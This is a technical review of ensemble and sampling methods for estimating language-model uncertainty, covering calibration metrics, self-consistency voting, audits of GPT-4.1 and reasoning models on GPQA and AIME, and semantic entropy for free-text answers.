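# Ensembles of language model samples and agents for estimating uncertainty

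## Confidence, calibration and groups of answers

A large language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and the amount of variation is a clue to how reliable the answers are. If someone asks a model twenty times what year a treaty took effect, getting the same year nineteen times is more reassuring than getting seven different years. An ensemble is a set of answers to one question that are combined or compared, and each sample, agent or model that contributes an answer is a member. Taking a majority vote or an average over the members can improve the answer. The spread of their answers can also help estimate how likely the answer is to be right, but this is harder because members can agree and all be wrong.

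The obvious alternative is to ask the model how confident it is, but this works only moderately well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets, from science trivia to law-school admission puzzles, and asked for a probability with each answer. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their preferred answer and got 79% of the questions right. The gap was widest on hard questions. When guessing a person's age at death to within one year, the models reported 34% confidence on average but had less than a 10% chance of being right.

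### How a model samples an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token in a fixed vocabulary it computes a score, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer picks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) and deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1, their probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 87%. At temperature 2, it falls to 45%, and the probability of denying the request rises to 8%.

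The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. One different early draw can therefore change the whole answer. For example, a run that draws "escalate" may never open the order.

*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that temperature controls how aggressively sampling explores a model's distribution and does not affect the model's knowledge. It doesn't change the model's scores either. A higher temperature therefore makes the members of an ensemble more varied without adding to their knowledge.

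As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the top-scoring token, and software usually treats a setting of 0 as always picking that token. The answers should then be identical, but on real services they often aren't. Thinking Machines' technical post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the sums. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the answers differ from that point on. In one test, which Nowrin recounts in course slides of the same title, 1,000 runs of a single prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 different outputs. This variation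 is a poor substitute for deliberate sampling because it depends on how busy the server is.

### What can differ between members

Repeated samples are the simplest members to produce: one model, one prompt, and only the random draws differ.

An agent is a model plus a prompt and often some tools, such as web search. Agents with different prompts may run on the same model, but each receives its own instructions, role or share of the evidence. Ten agents with the same model, the same prompt and no tools are equivalent to ten repeated samples.

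To make copies with different weights, developers start with one model and change each copy's internal numbers, for instance by giving each its own short round of extra training. Given the same prompt, the copies then assign somewhat different probabilities to the same next token. Different models come from separate training runs, often at separate companies, though much of their training text may overlap. Designers build panels of AI judges and groups of debating agents from these same components.

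### Calibration, ranking and the difference between them

Whatever the members, the output of interest is a confidence score for an answer, and there are several ways to grade one. A score has good calibration if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence (often ten groups, each ten percentage points wide) and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

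ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The Brier score is calculated without grouping answers. It is the mean of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

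These measures can disagree sharply, as ten invented answers show. Five of them are right.

| Answer | Right? | Raw confidence | Flat confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 98% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | yes | 96% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | no | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | yes | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | yes | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| 7 | no | 87% | 50% | 20% |
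| 8 | no | 86% | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | no | 85% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | no | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| ECE | | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The raw scores rank the answers well. The right answer has the higher confidence in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. But the scores are far too high as probabilities. The five answers in the nineties average 96% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the five in the eighties average 86% confidence and 20% accuracy. These gaps of 16 and 66 points average to an ECE of 0.41. The raw scores also have a worse Brier score than a constant guess of 50%. That guess is perfectly calibrated here, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that any constant guess has this weakness.

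The last column applies a recalibration, a rule that maps raw confidence to a better probability. Confidences in the nineties become 80%, and those in the eighties become 20%. The ECE of zero overstates how well the rule works, because the rule was derived from the same ten answers used to test it. A fair test needs new answers. AUROC falls slightly because the rule creates ties. The Brier score still improves because it measures both calibration and discrimination. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely from unlikely answers, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the corrected column, that is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

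A good ranking is enough for some purposes, such as selective answering, where a system replies only when its score clears a threshold and otherwise abstains or hands the question to a person. Using the raw column with a threshold of 90%, the system answers five questions and gets four right. At 96% it answers three and gets them all right. But the raw figures don't show where to set the threshold. Someone willing to accept one error in five might reasonably choose 80%, and the system would then answer all ten questions and get half of them wrong.

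The value of ECE depends on how many groups the analyst uses and how wide they are, and according to Lin and colleagues that choice can change which method scores best. ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) separately. On their age-at-death task, five "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were about as accurate as six ordinary chat models (54.2% against 52.8%) but much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

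### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model may be unsure because the question has no certain answer, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model lacks knowledge that others have, which they call epistemic uncertainty. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training data would let a model predict heads with better than 50% confidence.

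A standard formula separates the two by comparing several plausible models. It uses entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between yes and no:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement between models

If two models both give "yes" a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no", their average is again 50% and the total is again 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement, which the formula counts as epistemic. With a single model there is no disagreement to measure, so, as Lin and colleagues observe, the formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, including any that comes from lack of knowledge.

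Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In one of their examples, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by how many models remain plausible say it is close to its minimum. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the variation between repeated samples as a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

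Here, aleatoric uncertainty means the spread of one model's answers, and epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty about whether the model is right, estimated from disagreement between models. These labels are convenient but imprecise. For example, a model whose training data lacked some fact may give widely varying guesses, and that spread counts as aleatoric even though more training would remove it.

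### Condorcet's theorem and two senses of independence

The idea that agreement points to truth has a mathematical basis dating to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied majority votes on yes-or-no questions. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance exceeds one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right grows with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

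Take nine independent voters who are each right 68% of the time. The majority is right when five or more of them are:

Σ_{k=5}^{9} C(9, k) × 0.68^k × 0.32^(9−k) ≈ 0.87

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from nine. Nine mediocre voters make a fairly good one.

The independence condition is hard to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, their votes can still be dependent because they have common causes. For example, jurors who never speak to one another may all believe the same lying witness. Repeated samples from a language model have several common causes, since they share the same prompt, weights and training text.

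"Independent" can mean two things here, and they are easily confused. Given a particular model and question, the random draws are independent because the result of one sample doesn't affect the next. Independence of errors across questions is a much stronger property. It requires that, over a whole set of questions, learning that one member got a question wrong doesn't make it more likely that another member got the same question wrong. Repeated sampling doesn't provide this second property, because if one sample gets a question wrong, the next probably will too.

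In an extreme case, a model would answer 68% of yes-or-no questions correctly every time and the other 32% wrongly every time. Nine samples would always agree, and their majority would be right 68% of the time, the same as one sample. If nine voters met Condorcet's conditions and each had 68% accuracy, a unanimous vote would be right 99.9% of the time, so anyone who was equally confident in the model's unanimous answers would be badly overconfident.

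Real models fall between these poles, with a different chance of success on each question. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) note in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that when this chance is below one half, drawing more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong, even though the samples are independent. At 32% per sample, a majority of nine is right only about 13% of the time. The vote split can't be used to detect this, since a seven-to-two split is exactly as likely on a 32% question as on a 68% one. A later version of Condorcet's theorem, which allows for misleading questions, implies that with unlimited sampling, the majority's accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the model is right more often than wrong, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time. Similarly, averaging numerical estimates removes the random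 noise in individual samples but not the error they share.

Members that differ in prompt, weights or model may make different mistakes, but how often they do has to be measured. Lin and colleagues caution that agents with shared training histories may agree because their errors are correlated. One way to express the information lost to correlation is the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

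## Vote share among repeated samples of one model

The standard way to combine repeated samples is self-consistency, which has four steps:

1. Send the model the same question K times at a temperature above 0. Each time, it writes out some reasoning and then an answer.
2. Extract the final answers and ignore the reasoning.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Take the fraction of samples that gave this answer, the vote share, as the confidence in it.

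Suppose a model answers a word problem 16 times and gets 42 ten times, 36 four times and 48 twice. Self-consistency returns 42, with a vote share of 10/16, or 62.5%. The ten samples may have used different reasoning to reach 42. The vote works best when wrong answers vary enough that no single one gets many votes.

Xuezhi Wang and co-authors proposed the method's first three steps in 2022 as a way to raise accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, *Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.9% accuracy for single answers from GPT-3.5 and 85.2% for a vote among ten answers.

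Researchers then reused the vote share as a confidence score. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, compared it with P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. With 16 samples per question from the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, an open model, the vote share had an ECE of 0.085 on GSM8K, against 0.195 for P(True). On MathQA, a multiple-choice set, the figures were 0.035 and 0.273. For the base version of Mixtral on GSM8K, however, P(True) had the lower ECE (0.070 against 0.173), though the vote share still had the better Brier score.

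Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to turn the votes into a score. One is 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by K, which gives 1 − 3/16 = 81% in the example above. The other takes the winner's share of the votes against each other answer and multiplies these shares, which gives 10/14 × 10/12 = 60%. Counting distinct answers worked badly on MathQA because the answer options limit how many distinct answers are possible. The plain vote share was the most dependable of the three across settings.

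*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2024) covered eleven models and nine reasoning datasets and found that consistency scores had lower calibration error than existing correction methods. It also found that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, made calibration harder. Huang and colleagues measured expected calibration errors of 0.154 and 0.196 for the vote share of Qwen-turbo on two sets of school mathematics, mostly due to overconfidence. They reduced both to about 0.10 by having the model reflect on each answer that differed from the majority and add a warning to the next prompt. With this method, each sample depends on earlier ones, so the samples can't run in parallel and their noise is no longer independent.

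### Ding's audit on harder questions

School mathematics is a favourable case for the vote share, because the most common answer is usually right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the vote share on two harder sets: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

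The data came from 53 "runners" in a graduate computer-science course, who sampled OpenAI's three GPT-4.1 models (nano, mini and the full model) 50 times per question at temperature 1. Each runner compared two conditions on the same questions: nano with mini, mini answering directly with mini using chain of thought (a prompt that asks for reasoning first), or mini with the full model. The assignments overlapped, so several runners often sampled the same question. In total, they collected 265,000 samples on 394 questions.

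The vote share weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right. Ding measured the link with a rank correlation, which is 0 if two quantities are unrelated and approaches 1 as their orderings match. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally higher on AIME, where a model that is guessing has a thousand possible answers and rarely repeats one, than on questions with four options, where even random answers agree about a quarter of the time.

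These are the GPQA results. The two rows where mini answers directly come from different groups of runners, and each is paired with the row below it.

| Model and prompt | Mean vote share | Majority answer right | Vote share of 80% or more | Wrong among those | ECE | Brier score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano, direct | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| mini, direct | 80% | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
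| mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| mini, direct | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers and had the worst calibration. Its vote share was at least 80% on 77% of the GPQA entries (an entry is one runner's 50 samples on one question), and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. These figures imply that its majority answer was right about 52% of the time when the vote share was at least 80% and about 35% of the time when it was lower. For mini with chain of thought, the corresponding figures were 72% and about 38%, a gap twice as wide.

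Every Brier score in the table is also above 0.25, so on these questions a constant 50% guess would have scored better than the vote share used directly as a probability. Recalibration could recover some of the information in the ranking, but GPT-4.1's ranking contained little.

It is unclear why the largest model did worst. It was more repetitive than mini here but no more accurate. Ding points to a known side effect of training on human preferences, which can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. The audit didn't test this explanation.

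On 28% of the GPQA questions, every runner who sampled GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, even though the runners wrote their own prompts, so bad luck in sampling can't account for the errors either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such cases self-consistent errors and found that they stay as common or become more common as models grow. Majority voting lowers the chance of a right answer on these questions, as it does on any question that a model usually gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond and found that voting lowered that chance on 56.6% of the questions for one and 65.7% for the other.

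### Agreement on a letter

Some of the agreement in the audit depended on the order of the answer options rather than their content. Ding sampled mini and GPT-4.1 50 times each on 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order, then repeated this with two random orders. If the models had chosen by content, they would have picked the same option even when its letter changed. Mini gave the same majority answer under all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models also chose the letter D only about 15% of the time, whichever option it labeled.

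Mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the answer options were shuffled, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. With 48 questions, these drops are uncertain. Still, the test shows a shared error that more sampling can't remove. If all 50 samples receive the options in the same order, the model's preference for certain letters biases them all toward the same options.

### Other confidence signals, and a better use for agreement

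Other ways of getting confidence from the same model did not clearly improve on the vote share. On 50 GPQA questions with mini, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for the vote share, 0.21 for stated confidence (the average of ten self-ratings) and 0.19 for P(True). Their ECEs were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.39, respectively. The margins of error are wide enough that the true order could differ, and stated confidence was readable on only 39 of the 50 questions. Averaging the ranks of the three signals cut the ECE to 0.13 but did not improve the correlation, which was 0.30. The lower ECE may be partly an artifact of using ranks, since they average about one half and mini's accuracy on GPQA was also about one half.

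Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the answers reach a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, without increasing the error rate of the majority answer. For mini with chain of thought, it used 82% fewer. Stopping early adds no errors even when the consensus is wrong, because 30 more samples would only have confirmed the same wrong answer.

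Using agreement to decide which questions to pass to a larger model worked less well. A system that started with a cheap model and passed on questions with low agreement answered at most 36% of questions correctly, while using mini for every question got 40%. The hard questions went to GPT-4.1, which was more confident than mini but no more accurate.

### How far the audit carries

The audit's runners were course participants who may have shared code, their prompts varied, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 with recorded versions, one fixed prompt, 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had the higher mean vote share (89% against 82%) with the same accuracy (48%). Its calibration was again worse, but the sample was too small to establish that difference. A few GPQA questions also seem to have ambiguous or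 wrong answer keys, which would cause some confident answers to be wrongly marked as errors.

A bigger concern is age, since the recorded version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models have long overtaken it. A small check on three Claude models from Anthropic gives some reason to think the pattern holds in newer models. With ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, Opus 4.7, the largest, had a vote share of at least 80% on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall (63% against 58%) and was wrong on only 20% of the questions where its vote share was at least 80%. Ding calls this check exploratory because the temperature was unknown and these models may reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

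*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and measured how stable each answer was under repeated sampling, usually with 20 samples. Stability averaged 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could plausibly harm a patient. A stability threshold that excluded most of these dangerous errors would also exclude many right answers.

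### Models that reason before answering

Ding left out reasoning models, which are hard to compare with ordinary models because the two usually differ in many other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion parameters), four other models and five question sets, including GPQA Diamond and AIME, with eight samples per question and 74,944 samples in all.

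The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

collision = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that gave wrong answer a. If five wrong samples split three to two between two answers, the collision score is (3×2 + 2×1) / (5×4) = 0.4. If all five differ, the score is 0, and the right answer needs only two votes to win.

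Reasoning raised this score in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five question sets). For the smaller Qwen3, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA and from 0.14 to 0.26 on AIME. The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions on which both modes made at least two errors. This makes it less likely that the score rose only because the reasoning mode makes fewer mistakes and its remaining errors come from harder questions.

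Reasoning also made errors rarer, with the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right falling from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects on the benefit from voting roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, voting among eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors, with or without reasoning.

Agreement became a slightly worse confidence signal when reasoning was on. On the four sets other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. The change was inconsistent across question sets and disappeared in a comparison of different models. Reasoning probably reduces the number of wrong answers without making the remaining ones much easier to spot.

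Part of the difficulty with multiple-choice sets is their format, because a lucky guess counts as right and nothing in the model's output distinguishes it from knowledge. If a model knows some answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, the best possible AUROC is below 1. Althoubi calculates a ceiling of 0.735 for Gemma-3-12B, which got 39% of GPQA samples right. Its agreement score reached 0.605, which is poor, but less so when compared with that ceiling than with 1.

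Althoubi reports how well agreement ranks answers. The best figures for its calibration on reasoning models come from *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026). They ran nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters and drew 100 samples per question. The average ECE of the vote share was 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on general-knowledge and science questions. Both are far lower than the 0.41 that Ding found for GPT-4.1, but the questions were also easier than GPQA, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

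Studies also disagree somewhat about whether vote share or stated confidence works better for reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 17 tasks. With eight samples, stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than vote share on average, with AUROCs of 0.81 against 0.79 in mathematics and 0.73 against 0.71 in the humanities. In the experiments by Zollo and colleagues, stated confidence from one response reached 0.64, while vote share from 100 samples reached 0.84. The two studies used different models, prompts and numbers of samples, so it remains unclear which signal is better.

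Combining the two signals is safer than relying on one. Del and colleagues averaged the vote share with the mean stated confidence of the samples in the majority. With just two samples, this average reached 0.84 in mathematics and 0.75 in the humanities, better than either signal alone with eight samples. Two samples can only produce a vote share of 50% or 100%, so adding the stated confidence allows finer distinctions.

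### Learning confidence from agreement without labels

Repeated sampling is expensive for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens per answer. Zollo and colleagues therefore propose doing the sampling in advance. Their method, binary agreement calibration, needs a set of typical questions but no answer key:

1. For each question, sample two responses and record whether their final answers match.
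2. Compute a score from the first response alone, such as the average probability of its tokens.
3. Fit a curve that maps this score to the frequency of a match, with the constraint that a higher score never maps to a lower frequency.
4. In use, generate a single response, compute its score and read the confidence off the curve.

Whether two answers match is a very noisy measure of the model's consistency on one question, since the result can only be yes or no. The noise averages out across questions. If 200 responses have scores near 0.9 and the second answer matches in 130 cases, the average consistency at that score is about 65%. A small predictor trained on the model's internal state can also provide a more informative score for step 2.

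Averaged over 36 pairings of model and dataset, the results were:

| Confidence score | Responses per question in use | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Binary agreement, from token probability | 1 | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Binary agreement, with trained predictor | 1 | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
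| Vote share of 100 samples | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Same two-stage method, trained on correct answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

Binary agreement was as well calibrated as 100 samples and used a small fraction of the compute, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC column shows. This is a serious drawback for a system that has to decide which answers to withhold. When questions came from a different source than those in the training set, the average ECE of the version with a trained predictor rose to 0.110, which was still better than the 0.175 of raw token probability.

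The more basic limit is that the method learns how often the model repeats its answers. Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough questions, the method's confidence will match the model's consistency. More unlabelled data can't reduce the remaining error, which is the difference between consistency and correctness. This difference was large for GPT-4.1 in Ding's results on GPQA, where the mean vote share was 89% but the model was right about half the time. With that vote share, two samples would match roughly 80% of the time or more, so the method would learn an average confidence of at least about 80%.

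### Training on correct answers

Training a model on its actual accuracy, measured with an answer key, should solve this problem. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models this way, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model learned to predict, before answering, the probability that it would choose the right option. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics absent from the training set.

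Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with the consistency of the model's answers, which they calculated from the probabilities of the options as 1 − entropy / log(number of options). Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely. On medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was lower because the model reliably chose the same wrong option on some questions. Its accuracy on those questions was near zero, but its predicted accuracy was often high and never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing.

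Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test questions came from different specialties than the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medical questions, their confidence again tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the confidence was to consistency and the further from accuracy.

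The models seem to have learned their own strengths and weaknesses on familiar kinds of questions, and to have relied on the consistency of their answers elsewhere. On new topics, trained confidence can therefore stand in for the vote share with less compute, but it likewise can't distinguish false answers that a model gives consistently from true ones. The experiment covered only small models answering directly, so it doesn't show whether larger models, or models that reason first, can learn to recognise their consistent mistakes on unfamiliar topics.

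## Semantic entropy for free-text answers

Voting only works if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, as it can with numbers and option letters. Sentences rarely match word for word. Three samples from a model asked for the capital of France might be "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". A program that compared the text would count three different answers and report a vote share of one third, although the model gave the same answer every time.

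Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Lorenz Kuhn and co-authors introduced the measure in 2023. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which they called confabulations. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D instead.

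### Grouping answers by meaning

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten, at temperature 1.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, meaning that each must be true if the other is, put them in the same group. If an answer fits no group, it starts a new one.
3. Compute each group's share of the answers and the entropy of those shares.

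The entailment has to hold in both directions. "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998", but the reverse is false, because the service could have launched on another day that year. Either a small model trained to recognise entailment or a general language model can check this. The model often needs the question as input too, since "Paris" alone is not a claim. Ten answers require 9 comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ, with two entailment checks per comparison.

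Entailment models sometimes group answers incorrectly. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared an entailment model's groups with those of a human annotator, using 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions. On questions where the annotator found several meanings, the two groupings matched for 85% of answer pairs. Where the annotator found only one meaning, the entailment model still separated 11% of the pairs, which makes the language model look less certain than it is.

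### The entropy of ten answers

If n_i of the n answers fall into group i, the entropy is:

semantic entropy = −Σ_i (n_i / n) × ln(n_i / n)

Suppose ten answers form groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1. The four terms are:

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 1.09 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. Three equally likely answers would have nearly the same entropy (ln 3 ≈ 1.10). With ten samples, entropy ranges from 0, when all the answers share one meaning, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all their meanings differ.

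The vote share in this example is 60%. If the other four answers all agreed with one another, the vote share would stay the same, but the entropy would fall to 0.67. Unlike the vote share, entropy depends on how the minority answers are split.

This is the discrete version of the measure, which needs only the text of the answers. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model gave its wording, so it also needs token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform similarly, and McCabe and colleagues found that they assign almost identical shares to the groups on average.

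An entropy of 1.09 nats doesn't translate directly into a probability of being right. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists semantic entropy among the methods that need a further step to produce a confidence between 0 and 1. Recalibration can do this, but most studies report AUROC, which can be computed without it.

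Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different source than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

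To measure uncertainty in a longer text, researchers first split it into individual claims, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts, such as family in one and career in the other, even if the model has little uncertainty about any of them. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, added the original claim, computed the semantic entropy, and averaged it over the questions for each claim. This average distinguished false claims from true ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

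### Meanings that ten samples miss

An estimate from ten samples usually understates a model's true semantic entropy. The formula treats the observed shares as the true probabilities, so any meaning that hasn't come up gets zero probability. If a model chooses evenly among 20 meanings, its true entropy is ln 20 ≈ 3.00 nats, but the estimate from ten samples can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a small catch. Their standard solution, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the species caught only once. In the example with groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, two of the ten answers have a meaning that no other answer shares. If we set aside each answer in turn and compared it with the other nine, its meaning would be new two times out of ten. The chance that an eleventh answer has a new meaning is therefore about 20%, and the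 groups seen so far cover about 80% of the probability.

McCabe and colleagues convert this coverage into an estimate of the total number of meanings. With k groups seen, f of them only once:

estimated number of meanings = k × n / (n − f) = 4 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 5

The ten samples therefore probably missed about one meaning. The Chao-Shen estimator corrects the entropy by first multiplying each share by the coverage of 0.8, which gives 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08. It then divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in ten samples. That chance is only 57% for a meaning with a probability of 0.08, so the division increases the terms for rare groups to account for similar meanings that were not sampled. The correction raises the entropy in the example from 1.09 to about 1.42 nats.

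The Good-Turing estimate divides by zero if all ten answers differ, and adds nothing if every group has at least two answers. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, which uses the entailment model's probabilities for every pair of answers and can give a fractional number of meanings when answers partly overlap. Their hybrid takes the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone if all the answers differ. They use the result to correct the entropy in the same way.

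To measure the errors, they drew 100 samples per question from five open models with up to 12 billion parameters and treated the resulting entropy as the true value. The table gives the mean squared error of estimates from ten samples, averaged here over the five models.

| Question set | No correction | Good-Turing correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several articles) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
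| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Questions with many right answers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all twenty pairs of model and question set, but its errors are still large. On BioASQ, the typical error fell from about 1.3 to 0.9 (the square roots of the figures in the table). The hybrid can also overshoot, as it did on three questions where one model produced a very rare second meaning within its first ten samples and the correction treated this as a sign of many more meanings. The reference values are imperfect too, since even 100 samples can miss rare meanings and the grouping errors remain.

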